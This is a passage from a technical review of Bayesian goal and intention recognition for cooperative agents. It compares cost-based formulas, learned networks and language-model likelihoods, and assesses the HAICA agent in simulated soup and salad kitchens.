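If the actor is only walking somewhere, the observer can get the same ranking with less computation. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, replace c(G, not O) with the cost of the shortest route to G, which the observer can calculate once and store. They prove that this formula gives the same difference as the original unless every shortest route to the goal contains the observations.

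They then remove the history as well. Their single-observation formula is the cost of reaching the goal from the actor's current position minus the cost of reaching it from the start.

Suppose an actor on open floor can move up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. The onions are three squares to the left and three up, the tomatoes are four squares up, and the plates are three squares to the right and one up. The actor moves up twice and then left. The probabilities below assume equal priors and β = 1.

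| Item | Steps from the start | Steps still needed | Simple difference | Probability | Single-observation difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 | 0.78 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0.49 |
| Tomatoes | 4 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 0.19 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0.37 |
| Plates | 4 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 | 0.03 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0.14 |

The three steps already taken are the same whichever item the actor wants, so leaving them out lowers every difference by 3 and doesn't change the order. The probabilities do change, because adding a constant to Δ changes 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) by different proportions for different goals. With a plain exponential, exp(−βΔ), the constant would cancel when the observer divides by the total, and both formulas would give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

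The fixed-probability likelihood handles this walk badly. Up and left are equally good moves towards the onions at every step, but the search predicts only one of them. If it always chooses left, the moves predicted for the onions match one of the three steps and those predicted for the tomatoes match two, so the observer favours the tomatoes by 45 to one. If it always chooses up, the two goals tie.

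The observer can fix this by dividing α equally among all the first steps that lie on some shortest route. With α at 0.9 and six actions, the onions then get 0.85, the tomatoes 0.15 and the plates less than 0.01. This takes little extra computation, because one search outward from each item gives its distance from every square, and the observer can look up which neighbouring squares are closer. The observer could also compute softmax values from the same distances. In a kitchen with a fixed layout, graded values for walking therefore take hardly more computation than a single predicted action. Planning takes much more computation once it has to include handovers or other agents' movements.

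Masters and Sardina use the distances for an even simpler score, a radius around each goal. Within it, that goal is the most probable one, whichever route the actor took. For goal G and a rival G′, the radius is

r = [c(G, G′) + c(start, G) − c(start, G′)] / 2

and the observer uses the smallest value over all rivals. For the onions, r is 3 against the tomatoes and 5 against the plates, so the onions are the most probable item whenever the actor is fewer than three steps from them.

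### How well the cheaper formulas match

Masters and Sardina compared the formulas on 774 problems, set on 512 by 512 grids of game landscapes and connected rooms. In the rooms, the original formula took about a minute or more per problem and often ran past the three-minute limit. The simple formula took three to seven seconds and the single-observation formula about three. In the landscapes, the original took 17 to 56 seconds and the others less than four. The simple formula gave exactly the same probabilities as the original. The single-observation formula usually gave different probabilities, but it always ranked the same goal first or tied for first.

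The exception in the proof never came up in these maps, and Masters and Sardina had to construct it by hand. In their example, an actor walks straight up towards one goal, with two others farther off to the left and right. Every shortest route to the goal ahead starts this way, but only some of the shortest routes to the other two do. The original formula gives differences of −2, 0 and 0, making the goal ahead the most likely, while the simpler formulas produce a three-way tie. Masters and Sardina note that this happens routinely on a railway, where a passenger is on the best route to every remaining stop on the line. It is probably also common in a kitchen with corridors one square wide.

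The single-observation formula has a more serious limit outside route-finding, because the latest observation must reveal everything that affects the remaining cost. In one of their examples, an actor drops the only glass in a kitchen, then takes milk from the fridge. An observer that considers only the last action still assigns equal probability to a glass of milk and a cup of tea. In the soup kitchen, the observer can see what each agent holds and what is in each pot, so its observations could meet this condition, but the formula would need the cost of finishing a soup instead of the length of a walk.

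An observer that ignores the history also can't distinguish an actor who wandered to its present square from one who walked straight there. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) addresses this by measuring how inefficient the actor is likely to be and lowering the observer's confidence accordingly.

### Whether motion cues are enough

Although distances work well, two studies of human judgment suggest that a designer can go badly wrong by dropping planning altogether and scoring movements by simple cues, such as whether the actor is getting closer to something.

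Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, showed 20 people animations of two dots moving through a simple maze. For each dot, people said that it was approaching the other, that it was avoiding it, or that they couldn't tell. The animations combined four patterns of movement with seven layouts or path lengths. In three of the layouts, the dots moved identically and only the positions of the gaps in the walls differed.

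The cue models treated a move that shortened the distance to the other dot as a sign of approach and a move that lengthened it as a sign of avoidance. One version measured distance around the walls. The inverse-planning models assumed that each dot planned ahead. People's answers changed with the position of the gaps. The inverse-planning models predicted these changes, but the cue models gave the same answer every time. For example, when a dot moved towards the other although there was an exit behind it, people concluded that it was approaching, presumably because a fleeing dot would have used the exit. Without the exit, they were unsure. Baker and colleagues compared the patterns of answers but did not report correlations.

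In the first experiment of *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), sixteen people watched the path of the student looking for lunch. They rated how much the student wanted each truck and what the student had expected to find in the hidden parking spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to infer where they were from the path of someone who could. For example, if that person looks at the north spot, walks on until the west spot comes into view, then returns north, the favourite cart is probably in the west but closed, and the second choice is in the north.

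The cue model combined movement towards and away from each option, using 10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, all fitted to people's answers. Baker and colleagues also tested two reduced planning models. In one, the actor always knew where everything was, and in the other, walking carried no penalty. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgments.

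| Model | What the student wanted | What the student believed | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cues did worst at inferring which truck the student wanted, which could be one that was nowhere on campus. They matched the full model on beliefs, but their predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed finer differences between scenarios. On the hidden carts, a planning model that did not allow for false or uncertain beliefs did barely better than the cues. Most of the full model's advantage therefore came from combining planning with a model of what the actor knew.

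Neither study tested a model that predicts one action per goal, but its likely results can be inferred from how it works. Its route search accounts for walls, so moving a gap can change its prediction, whereas the cue models could not respond to that change. For a dot that wants to escape, the designer would need a planner that can look for exits, because the shortest route to a target does not show how to escape. Dropping the graded values would reduce accuracy most on the movements that people found ambiguous. If a move is the best way to approach and nearly the best way to flee, the observer should stay unsure, but the fixed-probability likelihood treats it as a match for approaching and a complete miss for fleeing.

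The soup kitchen version also uses the true position of every object, so it would share the failures of the model that assumes the actor knows everything. This matters little when both cooks can see the whole kitchen and the items they want don't move. In such a kitchen, getting closer along the shortest route is also what a planner would produce, so the objection to cues is much weaker. Both studies measure agreement with people's judgments, but an assistant needs the actor's real intention, which people can misjudge.

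### Writing full models more quickly

A full model also takes effort to program. According to MIT, the programming language memo grew out of a conversation in June 2024 among researchers who found theory-of-mind models too hard to build with existing tools. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes the language, which has special commands for what an agent chooses, thinks and observes. For example, one line can give Ali a softmax choice among bars, based on each bar's quality minus its distance from Ali's work. Placing that line inside a "thinks" command makes it part of Zoe's model of Ali. If Zoe then meets Ali at a bar, an "observes" command applies Bayes' rule, and Zoe can infer where Ali probably works.

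Memo also catches some mistakes. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar Ali chose. A programmer might accidentally let Zoe's choice depend on Ali's real location instead of averaging over the possibilities. This program won't run in Memo. In WebPPL, an older language for probabilistic models, a program with a similar mistake runs and predicts that Zoe and Ali will almost certainly meet.

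Memo also makes these models faster to run. In *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the speedup to array programming, which performs the same operation on a whole table of numbers at once and so suits graphics processors. The developers report on *memo*'s page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, that programs are a third as long or shorter and, in some cases, run at least 3,000 times faster.

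Even so, each added yes-or-no belief that the actor might hold doubles the work, so running 3,000 times as fast allows only about eleven more of them in the same time. For a model the size of the soup kitchen model, though, the speedup could make full inference fast enough to use during the task, if the robot has suitable hardware on board.

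## Likelihoods learned from data or supplied by language models

The designer of a full model has to write down how the actor plans, even in a programming language built for the purpose. The designer can instead train a neural network if there are enough recordings of behaviour, or ask a language model what people usually do if there are none.

### Predicting actions or predicting intentions

A network can supply the action likelihood by taking an intention and a situation as input and outputting a probability for each action. The observer uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule in place of the fixed-probability likelihood's 0.9 and 0.02, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. To train the network, the designer needs recordings that show which intention lay behind each action. Training usually minimises the average surprise at the recorded actions, which is lowest when the network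 outputs the true frequencies. If actors fetching an onion turn left 70% of the time in some situation, the ideal output for turning left is 0.7.

A network can also infer intentions directly from behaviour. Its output is then a posterior, so it replaces Bayes' rule, and the training data set the prior instead of the observer. Suppose the recorded actors fetched onions 60% of the time and plates 40%, and a network that sees only movements outputs 0.8 for the onion. Dividing the output odds of 4 to 1 by the prior odds of 1.5 to 1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the onion. An observer that can see the pot is full might start with a probability of 0.1 for the onion, and its posterior should then be 0.23.

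The observer can get this answer by dividing the network's odds by the odds in the training data and multiplying by its own prior odds. If the network reads the whole path at every step, the observer should always start from its original prior. Otherwise it would count the early moves repeatedly.

### Learning from many actors

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the learned approach with a network called ToMnet. One part of the network condenses an actor's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the actor's character. Another part does the same for the current episode. A final part combines both descriptions with the current situation and outputs probabilities for the next action, along with other predictions, such as which objects the actor will pick up. ToMnet falls between the two designs because it predicts actions, but from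 a learned description of the actor rather than from a named intention.

The simplest experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues shows how the training population becomes the observer's prior. Each actor on an 11 by 11 grid had fixed probabilities for five actions (four moves and staying put), whatever its surroundings. In some populations, most actors had one action they almost always took, while in others they mixed their actions. The researchers trained a separate observer network on 1,000 actors from each population. Each network saw up to ten past actions by a new actor and predicted the actor's next action.

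For these populations, Bayes' rule gives exact probabilities to compare with the network's predictions. If an actor took the same action in all n observations, the probability that it does so again is (c + n) / (5c + n), where c is low for populations of habitual actors. After one observation, this is 0.96 when c is 0.01 and 0.25 when c is 3. The network's predictions came close to the exact probabilities.

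A network trained only on habitual actors would therefore be far too confident about an actor from the mixed population. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this by running networks on actors from populations outside their training data, and concluded that each network had learned a prior suited to its own training population. A network trained on several populations together also learned to infer which one an actor came from. In later experiments with actors that had limited vision, ToMnet learned to predict behaviour based on false beliefs.

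### From behaviour straight to intentions

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise a partner's intentions in the game Overcooked. For each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile, the network outputs the probability that the partner has that intention. The game provides the correct labels for training. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each intention, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

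Ni and colleagues used simulated agents as training partners and gave them different habits by adding random rewards during their training. They then grouped the partners by how well they worked together. If two pairs of agents each score 100 with their usual partners and average 60 after swapping, their similarity is 0.6. Each group got its own specialised cooking policy. When the agent meets an unfamiliar partner, it uses the inferred intentions to find the most similar group and switches to that group's policy.

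This agent did better with unfamiliar partners than a single policy trained with all the training partners, and its advantage grew with their number. Team scores don't show how accurately the network recognises intentions, but a smaller experiment suggests that the inference helps. In that experiment, one agent signals a number from 1 to 4 using a private code of four letters, and the other has 16 rounds to work out the code and guess the numbers. Choosing a specialised policy by inference worked better than choosing one at random.

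Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, compared a learned network directly with a hand-written likelihood. Simulated pedestrians with stable preferences each walk to one of 24 destinations, some of which they may wrongly believe are closed. The network reads ten of a pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the current path so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses these and the current path to predict the destination. It was trained on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with the true preferences, beliefs and destinations taken from the simulator.

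The hand-written alternative sets its prior by counting how often the pedestrian has visited each place. Its softmax likelihood makes a step more probable the closer it ends to the destination. Doering and colleagues tuned only the rationality parameter. The table shows how often each method's top choice was the true destination.

| Pedestrians | Network, half the path | Bayes' rule, half the path | Network, whole path | Bayes' rule, whole path |
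|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 36.3% | 34.8% | 55.6% | 93.1% |
| Familiar, with new false beliefs | 34.4% | 34.0% | 51.9% | 94.4% |
| New, with new false beliefs | 38.0% | 39.8% | 55.9% | 94.2% |

The simulated pedestrians follow nearly shortest paths, so the hand-written likelihood suits them unusually well, and Doering and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit. The network also averages over all the points on a path, which dilutes the last and most informative one. Real pedestrians stop to talk and take detours, which would probably narrow the gap. Still, training on two thousand labelled walks gave little or no advantage over a likelihood that needs only a map and one tuned number.

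The network remained accurate with new pedestrians, but they differed from the training group only in their preferences and beliefs. They moved in the same way, so the experiment doesn't test the network on partners who choose their routes differently.

The network estimates beliefs and preferences separately, which makes it easier to inspect than ToMnet. If a designer changes the estimated belief about a destination to "closed", the predicted probability of that destination falls. But the belief estimates were poor. They scored 33% on a measure that combines how many of the reported closures were right with how many of the pedestrian's false beliefs the network found. Removing the belief part changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

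### Reading a likelihood from a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so a designer can get likelihoods from one without describing a planner. At each point in a text, a language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next word or word fragment, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities as action likelihoods. Its method describes the situation, a possible goal and a possible belief to the model, then reads off the probability of the action the person actually took. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with prior probabilities to infer the person's goal and belief.

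The method was tested on 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person searching a home for an object. Each question gives two hypotheses about the person's goal or belief. For example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that has no water glass inside. If she wants a water glass, the more likely hypothesis is that she thinks there is one in the microwave.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on the actions, goals and beliefs in 1,000 other synthetic videos, so that each model predicts actions given a mental state. The method then answered 75.3% of the questions correctly with GPT-J and 76.7% with LLaMA 2, compared with 65.3% and 59.7% without fine-tuning. People scored 93.0%, and the much larger GPT-4V, which answered the questions directly, scored 44.0%.

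The method's advantage over direct answers came partly from weak prompting. On a text-only version, two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 48.0% to 66.2%, while the method with GPT-J scored 71.7%. These language models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would answer directly.

### Asking whether an action is likely

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates an action's likelihood by giving a language model a goal, a belief and the action, and asking it to answer A if the action is likely or B if it is unlikely. One version of the prompt adds, "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." The likelihood is presumably the probability that the model assigns to A, since the method produces finely graded results.

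AutoToM also uses the language model to propose the hypotheses and to decide which mental states matter. It starts with the latest action and considers earlier ones only if the answer remains too uncertain. With GPT-4o, it averaged 80.9% accuracy on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o answering directly. On Jin and colleagues' questions, it scored 75.5%, about the same as their fine-tuned models, without any training of its own. Discarding implausible hypotheses early had little effect on accuracy, but AutoToM used 53% more text without this step.

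In conversation, an action is an utterance, and no planner can list everything a person might say. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose three to five possible intentions for the other speaker, with starting probabilities. After each utterance, GPT-4o estimates how probable that utterance was under each intention, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. The speaking agent, a smaller model called Qwen2.5-7B, receives the updated probabilities in its prompt. It asks questions when they are spread out and pursues its goal more directly when they are concentrated.

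Over 90 social scenarios, this raised the agent's overall score from 3.13 to 3.45. An agent that knew the partner's true intention scored lower overall (3.38) but higher on achieving its own goal (7.62 against 7.32). Xia and colleagues attribute the higher overall score of the agent with inferred intentions to the flexibility that comes with uncertainty. But that agent also received help at every turn from GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o also played the partner and graded the conversations. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of Bayes' rule from that of GPT-4o's advice, and it doesn't measure how often the inferred intention was correct.

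In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a robot and a person sitting opposite it build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's. The candidate goals are the pictures the person might have. A language model predicts moves for each candidate goal, and a second call scores how well those predictions match the person's moves so far. This score serves as the likelihood.

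Five graduate students each built structures with three versions of the robot: the full version, one that made no inferences about their picture, and one trained in advance by reinforcement learning. They needed the fewest steps with the full version and trusted it most. The pilot was small, but the version without inference used the same planner as the full version, so the comparison suggests that the inferences were useful.

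### Whether "likely" behaves as a probability

In all these systems, the observer multiplies numbers from a language model as if they were probabilities. Choosing correctly between two hypotheses requires only that the right one gets the higher probability, so a method can score well even if its likelihoods are far too weak or far too strong.

Two methods can give very different likelihood ratios in nearly identical cases. When Elizabeth is about to open the microwave, the method of Jin and colleagues treats this action as 1.82 times as likely if she thinks the glass is inside as it would be if she didn't. In a question from the same set, Mark wants a salmon and is about to open a microwave. AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 to his believing that the salmon is inside, which implies a ratio of about 500 to one if the two beliefs were equally probable beforehand. Both methods answer correctly.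 The higher ratio is easier to believe, since someone who thinks the microwave contains no salmon has little reason to open it, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the ratio should be 50 or 500.

The difference grows quickly over several actions. With a likelihood ratio of 1.82 per action, it takes seven actions to reach the 45-to-one odds that a single match gives under the fixed-probability likelihood. With a ratio of 500 per action, two actions give odds of 250,000 to one.

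Asking whether an action is likely also ignores the fact that the probabilities of all possible actions under one intention must add up to one, since several actions can all be "likely". Suppose a cook who wants an onion can start equally well by going up or left, and a cook with no particular aim might do any of six things. A step to the left might reasonably have probability 0.45 for the first cook and 0.17 for the second, which favours the onion by 2.7 to one. After five steps that fit the onion equally well, the odds are about 140 to one. A language model that follows the instruction to call anything possible "likely" could rate every step at 0.95 for both cooks, and the odds would not change. Vague intentions, which are compatible with almost any action, therefore seem more probable than they should.

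The observer can correct this by rating every available action under each intention and dividing each rating by the total for that intention. Likelihoods read from logits need the same correction if the model assigns some probability to impossible actions or to other wordings of the same action.

Dividing by the total doesn't remove errors in the ratings. If a model overstates the evidence for one intention by a factor of 1.5 at every step, the odds are wrong by a factor of 58 after ten steps. Random errors partly cancel, but a language model that is wrong about how cooks behave will probably make the same mistake each time.

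The building robot may also count the same evidence more than once. Its second call compares the predictions with all of the person's moves so far, and the formula then multiplies the score by the previous belief, which already reflects the earlier moves. If the robot applies both as written, a first move that favours one picture by two to one could be counted ten times by the tenth turn, contributing a factor of about 1,000 instead of two.

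AutoToM offers some indirect evidence on how such likelihoods behave over many steps. When Zhang and colleagues made it use every action instead of choosing the relevant ones, its average accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. They attribute this to unnecessary and possibly distracting information. Accumulated errors in the likelihoods could also lower accuracy, but they can't be the main reason, because the largest fall, from 86.9% to 79.1%, was on a set of short stories with few action likelihoods to multiply. On Jin and colleagues' videos, which have long sequences of actions, accuracy rose by one percentage point.

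Accurate probabilities matter more to AutoToM than these scores suggest, because it uses them to decide when to stop looking at earlier actions. With two possible answers and a typical set of mental states, it stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. A single overconfident likelihood can therefore end the search before AutoToM reaches the evidence that would have corrected it. The dialogue agent has a similar weakness, since false confidence would stop it from asking a useful question.

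Testing whether a language model's action probabilities match people's behavior requires recordings of people with known intentions. The designer collects all the actions to which the model gave a probability of about 0.7, for example, and checks whether people took them about 70% of the time. Rabinowitz and colleagues could make a stricter comparison for ToMnet because they knew the exact probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy and the amount of computation used, and Xia and colleagues report only conversation scores, so neither paper shows whether the probabilities match behavior. Until a designer has run such a test, it is safer to use these likelihoods to rank a few intentions after a few actions than to treat the final probability of an intention as a degree of confidence.

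If the test shows that the ratios are consistently too strong, the designer can raise every likelihood to a power below one and divide by the new total. A power of 0.5 turns a ratio of 500 into about 22. This is much like lowering α in the fixed-probability likelihood. A single power is enough if the errors are similar across situations.

### Programs that predict one action

A language model can instead write the predictor, with a simple rule converting its predictions into probabilities. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a routine, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, gives a language model an actor's observed behaviour and prompts it to write up to 30 short Python programs that might produce that behaviour. Each program predicts one action in each situation,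 and ROTE turns the prediction into probabilities with the fixed-probability likelihood. Each program therefore replaces both an intention and a route search.

The prior for a program is the probability that the language model gave to its text. Each additional word or symbol multiplies this probability by a number below one, so the prior favours shorter programs and can do so strongly. If each word or symbol has a probability of 0.9 on average, a program with 100 more of them than another starts at odds of about 38,000 to one against. With α at 0.9 and six possible actions, the longer program must match three more of the observed actions than the shorter one to offset this.

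ROTE also makes it less of a problem when the list lacks the right intention. If a program predicts none of the last 20 actions correctly, the language model writes a replacement. This improved early predictions when ROTE had only a few programs, but helped less when it had many.

The table shows how often each method predicted correctly, using its best result from three small language models. The first two rows cover predictions about ten steps ahead in a grid world with six actions. The last row covers predictions of the next action in a robot simulator with 19 household actions, such as picking something up.

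| Actor | ROTE | Language model predicting directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People in the grid | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Simulated household agent | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Random guessing would score about 17% in the grid and 5% in the household, so AutoToM did no better than chance in two of the three tests. It scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests those models failed to produce usable answers. Its designers used the far larger GPT-4o, so these results show mainly that AutoToM needs a capable language model. ROTE also beat networks trained to imitate the recorded behaviour.

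The people in the grid were acting out ten routines, such as patrolling the walls or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues found that ROTE predicted their next action as accurately as another 25 people did. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive routines, but people were much better at anticipating goal-directed behaviour, such as moving the blocks. This is a serious limitation for a kitchen, where most actions serve a goal.

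Accuracy also depended on the prompts. When the language model first summarised the household in prose and then wrote programs from the summary, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 16.0%, probably because the summary left out details that the programs needed. Requiring each program to follow a strict set of states lowered accuracy less, to 44.0%.

A designer can read the programs but can't always infer an intention from them. One published example for the grid picks a random move whenever the actor isn't standing on a block. Another, for the household, explores when it can and otherwise tries to pick something up, which is too little information for an assistant to fetch the right ingredient.

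### What the alternatives cost

A trained network needs its data in advance, a language model that rates actions needs computation at every step, and ROTE does most of its computation when it writes the programs.

| Source of the likelihood | Needed in advance | Work for each new action | What a designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability for one predicted action | List of intentions, route search | One short search per intention | Each prediction and the number of matches |
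| Network that predicts actions | Recordings with known intentions | One run of the network per intention | The probability of each action |
| Network that outputs intentions | Recordings with known intentions, from similar actors | One run of the network | The final probabilities and any estimates along the way |
| Language model that rates actions | Prompts | At least one rating per intention | Each rating, but not how it arose |
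| Programs written by a language model | Prompts, a description of the task for the programs | One run of each program | The code and the number of matches |

The fixed-probability version needs far less data than the others. Its only parameter, α, can be a guess, and a hundred steps by an actor with known intentions would be enough to estimate an α of 0.9 to within about 0.03. A network also has to learn how actions depend on the situation, so the examples here used a thousand or more recordings. Those recordings all came from simulators that supply the true intentions automatically. In a real kitchen, someone would have to ask the cooks what they intended or label the recordings by hand.

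Once trained, a small network is fast enough to use at every step, while language models are much slower. AutoToM made about 30 calls to GPT-4o per question on average, and about 117 per question when it had to use every action in Jin and colleagues' videos. Rating twelve intentions at each of the 400 steps in one episode of the soup kitchen would take 4,800 ratings, or 28,800 if the observer rated all six actions to divide by the total. ROTE may generate up to 60,000 words and symbols before its first prediction, but the finished programs run very quickly. Jha and colleagues found that, over long sequences of predictions, ROTE was orders of magnitude faster than methods that call a language model at every step.

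In the soup kitchen, the designer already knows the intentions and the agents already have a route search, so a language model would mostly supply knowledge that the observer has. It would be more useful in a conversation or an unfamiliar household, where nobody can list the intentions in advance. Even there, it can propose the intentions and predict an action for each, while a fixed α measured on real behaviour determines how much each match between predicted and observed actions counts.

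## What the cooking experiments show about the simple version

Pöppel and colleagues write that the fixed-probability likelihood is "sufficiently reliable" even in its simple form. Their evidence is how well complete agents cook, so how well it supports this claim depends on how those agents use the intentions they infer.

### Belief resonance

A HAICA agent keeps probabilities for its own next intention as well as for its partner's, and acts on whichever of its own is most probable. It begins with a prediction of what its goal requires. For tomato soup, that might be fetching a tomato or a plate. It then shifts this prediction towards what it thinks its partner intends, a step that Pöppel and colleagues call belief resonance:

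P′(i) = (1 − SP) × P(i) + SP × Q(i)

P(i) is the agent's own prediction for intention i, and Q(i) is the probability it infers that its partner has that intention. SP is the susceptibility parameter, from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent ignores its partner, and at 1 it replaces P(i) with Q(i). The agent treats goals the same way.

Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to fetching a tomato and 0.4 to fetching a plate, and is as sure as it can be that its partner wants a plate. With twelve intentions, flattening reduces that belief to 0.40 for the plate and leaves 0.05 for the tomato. If SP is 0.2, the tomato stays ahead by 0.49 to 0.40. The plate overtakes it once SP exceeds 0.36. Without flattening, an SP of 0.17 would be enough, so a good value for SP depends on how strongly the agent flattens its beliefs. Pöppel and colleagues varied SP but not the flattening.

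Finally, the agent combines the result with what the kitchen allows at that moment, giving this evidence more weight when the prediction is vague or conflicts with it. If something blocks the way to the plates, the agent fetches the tomato after all. (The printed formula for this step has a sign the wrong way round and would push the belief away from the evidence. The version without resonance has the sign one would expect.)

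Resonance always pulls an agent towards doing the same thing as its partner. That helps when the agent doesn't know which soup to make. But if the soup needs only one plate and the partner is already fetching it, correctly inferring the partner's intention makes the agent more likely to waste a trip fetching another.

### Soup when both agents know the orders

Pöppel and colleagues ran pairs of HAICA agents in the five soup kitchens for 20 episodes of 400 steps, and tried every combination of SP values in steps of 0.1. Without resonance, the pairs averaged between 123.75 points in "cramped" and 268.5 in "asymmetric". Two agents did better than one in every kitchen except "cramped".

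Resonance added little. The best combination of SP values raised the score in "asymmetric" to 270.5, or about one extra soup every nine episodes. The two averages have standard errors of 3.6 and 3.9 points, so the gain could easily be chance. It is also the best result from 66 pairs of values, and if SP had no effect, the highest of 66 such averages would typically be about nine points too high.

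The agents made soup without resonance even in kitchens like "forced", where they must hand things over and where Pöppel and colleagues had expected resonance to matter most. When an agent can't use an ingredient itself, handing it over is the only useful thing it can do, whatever its partner intends. The hand-written checks therefore produce the cooperation.

An agent with SP set to 0 doesn't use its inferences about its partner. If it scores about as well at 0 as at the best SP values, its score can't show whether the inferences were right.

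### Soup when one agent does not know the orders

In a second, more informative condition, one agent no longer saw the orders and always treated the two soups as equally likely to be wanted. Without resonance, these pairs scored lower than pairs in which both agents knew the orders. With the best SP values, they recovered most of the loss in every kitchen except "forced", and often scored close to fully informed pairs.

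The best values followed a sensible pattern, so choosing the best of many settings probably doesn't explain this. The informed agent had an SP of 0 or 0.1, while the agent that couldn't see the orders had values from 0.2 in "spacey" to 0.9 in "ring". The second agent had to learn about the orders from its partner's behaviour and the state of the kitchen, so its inferences must have carried some useful information.

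The action likelihoods didn't need to provide much information in these experiments. If each of the two open orders is equally likely to be for either soup, half the time there is one order for each, and the agent is right to treat the soups as equally likely. It lacks information only when both orders are for the same soup, and then it only has to work out which of the two soups that is. It may be able to do so without using its partner's movements, because a partner carrying a tomato is probably making tomato soup whichever way it walks. Pöppel and colleagues didn't test how much of the recovery came from the action likelihood and how much from checks like this on what the partner is carrying.

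In "forced", they suspect that the agent with the pots has little choice about what to do, whether or not it knows the orders, and that the agent with the ingredients can only guess if it learns nothing useful from its partner. An agent that puts whatever arrives on the counter into the pot moves in much the same way for either soup. If they are right, even a perfect likelihood would give a ratio close to one, and the failure is not evidence against the simple version.

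### The same inference with very different scores

Scores fell substantially when both agents had SP values above 0.6. Each agent then kept replacing its own plans with those it inferred for the other, so neither led. More accurate inference wouldn't have solved this, since an agent would still adopt a confused partner's intention after inferring it correctly.

Pöppel and colleagues also changed when the inferred intention enters the calculation. In the usual version, the agent mixes it in first and then checks the result against what the kitchen allows. When they reversed the order, only SP values close to 0 worked well. In "ring", "forced" and "cramped", pairs mostly failed to complete any orders if either agent's value was above 0.5. Both versions used the same method of inference, so a team's score can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the likelihood.

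### Comparison with trained agents

Pöppel and colleagues also made a comparison using the scores of agents from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). These agents learned to cook by reinforcement learning in a population, where copies of the best agents, with altered training settings, repeatedly replaced the worst. The comparison covered only onion soup in four kitchens, one of which had a slightly different layout.

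HAICA scored slightly lower than the trained agents in the "cramped", "ring" and "forced" kitchens, and clearly higher in "asymmetric", where the trained agents tended to use only one of the two pots. A planner that computed near-optimal joint plans for both cooks beat HAICA in the two kitchens where this was feasible.

This is a good result for an agent that needs no training, but it provides almost no evidence about theory of mind. Onion soup is the only dish to make, so neither agent is uncertain about the other's goal. The advantage in "asymmetric" came from using a second pot while the first was cooking, which doesn't require inferring anything about the partner.

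### Salad against Bayesian Delegation

The comparison with Bayesian Delegation is closer to a test of the likelihood, because both systems use Bayes' rule to infer what a partner is doing. Pöppel and colleagues put HAICA into the salad program that Wang and colleagues published, and ran each system 20 times in each of the nine scenarios. A run counted as a success if the agents delivered the whole order within 100 steps.

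Bayesian Delegation normally simulates up to 100 runs of 75 steps to estimate the value of actions. Pöppel and colleagues also tested two versions with much less planning.

| System | Steps | Success rate | Seconds per step | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICA without resonance | 71.4 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| HAICA with the best SP values | 60.8 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| Bayesian Delegation, normal planning | 36.5 | 0.92 | 55.9 | 2,112 |
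| Bayesian Delegation, 2 runs of 10 steps | 51.0 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 67 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 1 run of 1 step | 77.1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 21 |

Speed is the strongest practical argument for HAICA. With the best SP values, it succeeded almost as often as full Bayesian Delegation and finished an episode about 1,600 times as fast. Bayesian Delegation needed 28 seconds of computation per agent at every step, which is far too slow for a robot that has to keep up with a person.

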